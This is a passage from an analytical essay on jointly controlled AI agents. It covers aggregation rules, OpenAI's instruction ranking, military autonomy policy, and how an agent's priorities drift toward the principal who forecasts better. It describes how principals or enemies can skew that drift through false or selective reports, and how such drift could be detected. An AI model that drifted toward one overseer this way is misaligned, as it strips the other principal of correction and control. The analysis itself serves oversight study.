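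Geometric pooling also gives a principal more power to distort the forecast. If the legislature reports a 0.1 percent chance of a signal instead of 10 percent, the linear pool falls from 20 to about 15 percent, while the geometric pool falls from 18 to 2 percent. A report of zero makes the geometric pool zero, whatever the executive believes. In the frozen lake experiment, the principal who thought slipping was impossible lost all its weight after one slip. With geometric pooling, that principal would have forced the agent to consider slipping impossible too.

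### Vetoes and ranks

The remaining rules in the table leave more control with the principals. Under unanimity with a default, the force keeps the posture specified in the contract until both principals order a change. Its conduct is very predictable, because one principal's change of mind has no effect. The principals can correct it together, but each can block a correction that the other needs.

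The choice of default therefore strongly affects the outcome. If the default were the rear posture, the executive would ask for the middle one, and the legislature would refuse because it would lose 10. A default can also become outdated. Suppose the middle posture is the default and damage to a base reduces its value to 5 for each principal. Each would block the other's favorite posture, although both would accept a coin toss between forward and rear, worth 15 to each. A unanimity rule therefore works better if the principals can vote for lotteries as well as postures.

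Ranking the principals avoids deadlock by deciding in advance whose wishes prevail. The force always goes forward if the executive ranks first and always goes to the rear if the legislature does. The top-ranked principal can change the force's conduct at any time. The other principal is no longer protected by the middle posture or by forecasting better, since correct predictions don't improve its rank.

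OpenAI uses a ranking to settle conflicts between the people who instruct its models. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an order adopted in September 2025 that runs, from highest to lowest authority, root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules come from OpenAI, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Developers are the businesses and programmers who build products with the models, and users are the people who talk to the models. Guidelines are defaults that the parties above them can change.

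OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when two instructions conflict, a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of the higher-ranking one. OpenAI's safety rules override a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user's request to be made fun of generally overrides a default policy against abuse.

This differs from the ranking in the patrol example because it applies only to instructions, not to everything a principal might want. An executive who ranks first and has a preference about every posture leaves the legislature nothing to decide. If the executive instead issued only a few firm prohibitions, such as never firing first, the legislature could choose the posture. A lower-ranking principal's control therefore depends on how much the higher ones leave open. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is designed to leave a good deal open, since the assistant obeys developers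 and users unless an instruction falls into a category that requires it to refuse or give a safer answer.

OpenAI can also rewrite the ranking. Its release notes list four revisions of the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. The first moved root rules above system instructions; previously, the two had equal authority. The second clarified that a model may sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user intended. In a shared patrol force, such a rule could give influence to whoever supplies the intelligence reports.

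A ranking makes conduct predictable only if the agent follows it. In March 2026, OpenAI published tests meant to measure how well models follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec "a north star" that the company is still bringing its systems closer to. Rules written in ordinary language also leave the model to decide whether two instructions conflict, a question that doesn't arise in the patrol example because the contract lists every posture and its value.

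A company can reasonably rank itself above its customers, who are free to use another product. Two governments that build a system together are less likely to accept a ranking, because putting the executive first means agreeing to the forward posture before the patrol begins. They could divide the ranking by subject, with one government's instructions prevailing on where the force goes and the other's on when it may fire. Each would keep some lasting control, but they would still have to negotiate which decisions belong to which subject.

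## Would a jointly controlled military AI drift toward one principal?

Drift is a lasting movement of the agent's conduct toward the aims of one principal. For a military force, the priority-shifting theorem predicts it under four conditions:

- The force's objective comes close to ex ante Pareto optimality. It judges each principal's interests by that principal's own forecast, and its weights follow the evidence.
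- The principals' aims conflict. If both want the same thing, the shift only improves the force's judgment.
- They disagree about something the force will observe.
- Their agreement holds after one of them starts to lose.

An executive and a legislature meet these conditions less well than two allied states do, though the agreement is fragile in both cases.

| Condition | Executive and legislature | Two allied states |
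|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimal objective | Unlikely, because the executive usually has sole command | Possible, because neither state commands the other |
| Conflicting aims | In part: both want to deter attacks, but they may differ over cost and the risk of war | In part: each puts its own territory first |
| Disagreement about observations | Common, though often one side simply knows more | Common, especially if one state is nearer the threat |
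| Lasting agreement | Weak, because budgets and elections reopen it | Weak, because either state can leave |

Allies have left a shared force in the middle of an operation. NATO members jointly own a fleet of AWACS radar aircraft, which multinational crews fly from a base in Germany. In March 2011, Germany abstained when the UN Security Council authorized the use of force in Libya, then withdrew its crew members from the AWACS aircraft over the Mediterranean. Days later, the German parliament approved up to 300 personnel for AWACS flights over Afghanistan, which eased the burden on Germany's allies. The aircraft over the Mediterranean kept flying with other countries' crews.

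Germany could therefore keep out of one mission without stopping it or leaving the alliance. Its legislature also had a say. In 2008, Germany's Constitutional Court had ruled that the government should have asked the Bundestag before German crews joined AWACS patrols over Turkey in 2003. The German case is evidence about the right to leave. It isn't evidence about drift, because NATO decides by consensus and gives no member extra weight for good forecasts. But an autonomous aircraft has no crew to withdraw, so two states that shared a fleet of them would have to write an equivalent right into the contract if they wanted one.

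### What today's military systems are built to do

No fielded or planned military system in the public record has an objective like the one in the theorem. American policy assumes a single chain of command. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the rules for weapons that can act on their own. According to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego to the defense secretary (2026), the directive requires such weapons to work as intended, stay within geographic limits, let people terminate their operation and resist manipulation by an enemy. A weapon could meet all of these requirements without balancing one principal against another.

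The revision he was worried about came from a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 (NSPM-11). According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that the update should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. As an aggregation rule, the chain of command ranks the principals with the executive at the top.

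Congress is not in that chain, so it influences the weapons mainly through laws, money and appointments. The Pentagon wants to create an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can set up the command under existing law and need only notify Congress within 60 days. But the Senate must confirm its four-star commander, and the special budget powers the Pentagon wants may require new legislation. Congress can also withhold funds. A stopgap spending law barred the Pentagon from starting most new programs before December 11, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

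In *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994), the political scientist Deborah Avant studied how this kind of divided control affects human armies by comparing the US Army in Vietnam with the British army in the Boer War and in Malaya. The American president and Congress answer to different voters, and they had trouble agreeing on how to supervise the army. It kept preparing for conventional war even though President Kennedy wanted it to learn counterinsurgency. The British cabinet and its majority in Parliament kept or lost power together, and their army adapted more readily.

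The comparison covers only a handful of wars, and Britain's long colonial experience may explain some of the difference. Still, it suggests that an agent can drift by following its own habits when its principals can't agree to correct it. The theorem leaves out this kind of drift because its agent has no habits, but a model trained by a private company may well have some.

AI companies have also tried to keep some control. In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic fell out over terms of use, because Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) treats NSPM-11 as partly a response to this dispute, although the memorandum includes a waiver for an Anthropic model that the National Security Agency uses. Under NSPM-11, agencies must end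 contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. They must also make sure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify a system. This wording leaves open whether an ally that owned half of a system could hold an off switch.

International law is unlikely to settle such questions soon. Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief* reports that 128 countries agreed in Geneva in November 2026 to "elaborate" rules on autonomous weapons over the next two years, but not to negotiate a binding treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of these weapons. Allies who wanted to share an autonomous force would have to write their own safeguards.

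### Deference that nobody designed

A force could come to favor the better forecaster even if nobody wrote this into its objective. Suppose it receives forecasts from both principals' staffs, and training raises its trust in whichever staff predicts better. A standard method called exponential weighting multiplies the trust in each staff by $e^{-\text{loss}}$ after every forecast. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the staff gave to what happened, the trust in staff $j$ changes as follows:

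$$w^j \;\longrightarrow\; w^j\, e^{\ln \mathbb{P}^j(o)} \;=\; w^j\,\mathbb{P}^j(o).$$

These equal the theorem's priority weights once they are rescaled to add up to one. Whether they cause drift depends on how the force uses them. If it uses them only to combine the two forecasts, it learns about hostile signals without changing the balance between the principals' aims. But staffs often send recommendations instead of probabilities, and a recommendation mixes a forecast with an aim. Suppose the executive's staff always recommends the forward posture and the legislature's staff always recommends the rear. If the force has learned to follow the staff with the better record, nine signals in 30 days will raise its trust in the executive's staff to 0.99, and it will adopt the forward posture.

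Nobody seems to have tested this argument on a system with two principals. Training on outcomes may also favor one principal more directly, because someone has to decide what counts as a good outcome. The leaders of Project Agincourt, the Pentagon program preparing the new command, wrote in October 2026 that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems grow and which they cut (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). Such trials select for whatever the Pentagon's scoring rewards, so they could build the executive's aims into a system without any contest between the principals' forecasts.

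Exercises are also a poor guide to how often hostile signals occur, because they are held to practice responding to those signals. If the patrol force treated three staged signals in a row as real, the odds in the executive's favor would rise 27-fold.

A system that stops learning before deployment can still drift. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* distinguishes static AI systems, which learn only from fixed training data, from systems that keep updating in use. Most systems are static, and static systems are easier to test. But the policy in the theorem is also fixed before the agent starts work, and a model's priorities can shift even with frozen parameters if it can remember what it has observed. To detect drift, testers would have to run the system through long simulated histories, some with many signals and some with few, and compare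 its choices at the end.

Such tests will matter more as people hand over more decisions to AI. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

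### One attack in eleven years

A force that guards against invasion may wait decades for the kind of evidence the patrol force sees every day. Suppose two allied states share an autonomous force on a border. The eastern ally, which is nearer the threat, puts the chance of an attack at 2 percent a year, while the western ally puts it at 0.5 percent. The allies start with equal weights. The postures have the same values as in the patrol example, with the eastern ally in the executive's place, so the force goes forward when the eastern ally's weight is above 2/3 and moves to the rear when it is below 1/3.

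A quiet year multiplies the odds in the eastern ally's favor by 0.985 (0.98 / 0.995), while an attack multiplies them by 4 (0.02 / 0.005). After ten quiet years and then an attack, the odds are

$$\left(\frac{0.98}{0.995}\right)^{10}\times\frac{0.02}{0.005}\;\approx\;0.859\times 4\;\approx\;3.44.$$

| Record so far | Eastern ally's weight | Posture |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | middle |
| Ten quiet years | 0.46 | middle |
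| An attack in the eleventh year | 0.77 | forward |
| 35 more quiet years | 0.669 | forward |
| 36 more quiet years | 0.665 | middle |

Ten years of peace have almost no effect on the force's posture, but one attack changes it for more than three decades. Without an attack, the force would move to the rear after 46 years.

The attack is only modest evidence that the eastern ally forecasts better. The chance of at least one attack in eleven years was 20 percent by the eastern ally's figures and 5 percent by the western ally's, so an attack was unlikely but plausible even if the western ally was right. A weight of 0.77 reflects this fairly well, but the posture does not, because it changes completely once the weight crosses 2/3. The western ally goes from 20 points to none on evidence that would leave most people undecided.

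The result also depends on the western ally's exact estimate of how likely an attack is. If it had put the yearly chance at 1 percent instead of 0.5, the same record would have brought the eastern ally's weight to only 0.64, and the force would have stayed in the middle. Nobody could tell from one border's historical record which figure was right, so the posture would depend on how the western ally happened to turn a vague belief that attacks are rare into a number.

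The better forecaster would not reliably win within the lifetime of the force either. Even if the true chance of attack is 2 percent a year, there is a 55 percent chance that 30 years will pass without one. The eastern ally's weight would then fall to 0.39, even though its forecast was correct. On average, the odds would take about 360 years to reach 100 to 1 in its favor.

### Who controls the evidence?

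If a single incident can move the force, the principals will argue over what counts as one. Suppose a drone crashes into a border post in the eleventh year. The eastern ally's weight rises from 0.46 to 0.77 if the force records the crash as an attack, and stays at 0.46 if it records an accident. An eastern officer who writes the incident reports can therefore move the force forward by reporting the crash as an attack.

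The western ally can protect itself by including the officer in its world model. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.5 percent chance each year of a real attack and a further 1.5 percent chance of a false report of one. It then expects a report of an attack in 2 percent of years, the same as the eastern ally, so a report doesn't change the weights. But the weights also stay the same when the attack is real. A better solution would be for both allies to investigate each incident and agree on the label, although either could then stall.

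A principal can also mislead the force without a single false report. In the patrol example, three signals in 30 days leave the executive with a weight of 0.03. Now suppose the executive's office passes on all three signals but only nine of the 27 quiet days. The force calculates

$$3\times 1.10 \;-\; 9\times 0.25 \;\approx\; 1.03$$

in log odds, which gives the executive a weight of 0.74 and sends the force forward. To avoid this, the force must count days without a report as evidence too. Pointing the sensors at a busier strait has a similar effect, unless both principals' models specify how many signals to expect there.

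An enemy can also influence the evidence, since it sends the signals. If the patrol force reconsidered its posture every day, an enemy could keep quiet for three days to lower the executive's weight from 0.50 to 0.32 and move the force to the rear. Homeland Security Newswire warns that adversaries can use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort what an adaptive weapon learns. With shifting weights, these tactics would change whose interests the weapon serves as well as what it believes.

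In the United States, the executive holds most of the evidence about military AI, and Congress has to ask for it. Banner and Backbone report that under an executive order of November 2026, federal contractors must notify the White House when Congress asks about their work. Congress also has its own investigators at the Government Accountability Office. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the office's survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Without monitoring, a principal might not learn in time that a system's conduct had changed.

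### When the force provokes the signals

The example so far assumes that the patrol force's conduct doesn't affect the signals, but a forward posture might provoke them. Suppose signals come on 30 percent of days when the force is forward and on 10 percent of days otherwise, but neither principal knows this. Whatever the force does, the executive expects signals on 30 percent of days and the legislature expects them on 10 percent.

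The first few days can then determine which principal appears to be right. The force starts in the middle. A signal on the first day raises the executive's weight to 0.75 and sends the force forward, where signals become as frequent as the executive predicted and the odds move further in its favor on average. If the first three days are quiet, the force moves to the rear, where signals are as rare as the legislature predicted and the odds move in the legislature's favor. In both cases, the favored principal's forecast looks accurate, but its rival's would have looked just as accurate if the force had moved in the opposite direction.

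The theorem accounts for the force's own actions when scoring each forecast, but it can't supply a model that neither principal has. Suppose the legislature understands the provocation and correctly expects a 30 percent chance of a signal each day when the force is forward and 10 percent otherwise. After an unlucky signal on the first day, the force still goes forward. Both principals expect the same number of signals there, so the weights stop changing and the executive keeps its 0.75. The legislature's model is correct, but the force would have to pull back to observe the days that could show this.

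An exactly Pareto optimal force would have a reason to pull back to the middle posture as a test, provided the patrol was long enough. At weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the middle posture scores 2.5 points a day less than the forward one. But the force gives the legislature's model a 25 percent chance of being right, and if the test confirmed that model, the force could move to the rear, which is worth 30 points a day to the legislature. The test result is therefore worth up to 7.5 points a day (0.25 × 30) for the rest of the patrol. A simpler system that chose the best posture for today's weights would stay forward indefinitely.

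### A lost check or a lost bet?

A legislature that lost its weight in this way would lose its constitutional check on the executive. Voters give a legislature a say over war whether or not its members are good at predicting hostile signals. The check is supposed to work even when the executive is better informed, because the legislature may object to the executive's aims rather than its facts.

Elections make the problem worse. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control on January 3, 2027. According to Greenberg Traurig, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee has said that oversight of the Pentagon and the administration will be his party's top priority there. Suppose a patrol force had been running on the old majority's forecast, and nine signals in a month had reduced the legislature's weight to 0.01. The new majority would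 inherit that weight even though it made none of the predictions behind it. If the contract let it adopt the executive's forecast, the two principals would agree from then on, so the weight would stay at 0.01.

Critch has similar worries. In the interview with Filan, he compared the process to a stock market that gives a lot of resources to whoever predicts it best, and said he hoped that AI would not permanently shut out large numbers of people or value systems. In his view, rewarding the better forecaster gives up fairness to get cooperation. He wants the institutions that govern powerful AI to share their information, so that none of them starts at a disadvantage. The executive would then have to show the legislature its intelligence before they negotiate, which might leave them less to bet on.

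The argument for allowing this drift is that the legislature agreed to defer to whoever judged the threat better, and expected its own judgment to prove better. If signals had been rare, the executive would have lost influence in the same way. Keeping the legislature's say equal after it has dismissed real threats for years could also get people killed, so it may be wise to agree in advance to defer to the better forecaster.

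But this argument supports only relying on the executive's forecast. A force with fixed weights and a shared forecast would do that without favoring the executive's aims. Drift adds only that the executive's aims gain weight as winnings from the bet, so its defenders have to appeal to the legislature's consent. Legislators who consent are betting power that belongs to their voters and successors.

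The argument that the principals consented is stronger for two allied governments, since each could have kept its own force. They would still be unwise to let one attack decide the posture for the next 36 years. They could let the force adjust its forecasts by itself but require a joint decision before it changes posture after an attack, when both will want to be consulted anyway.
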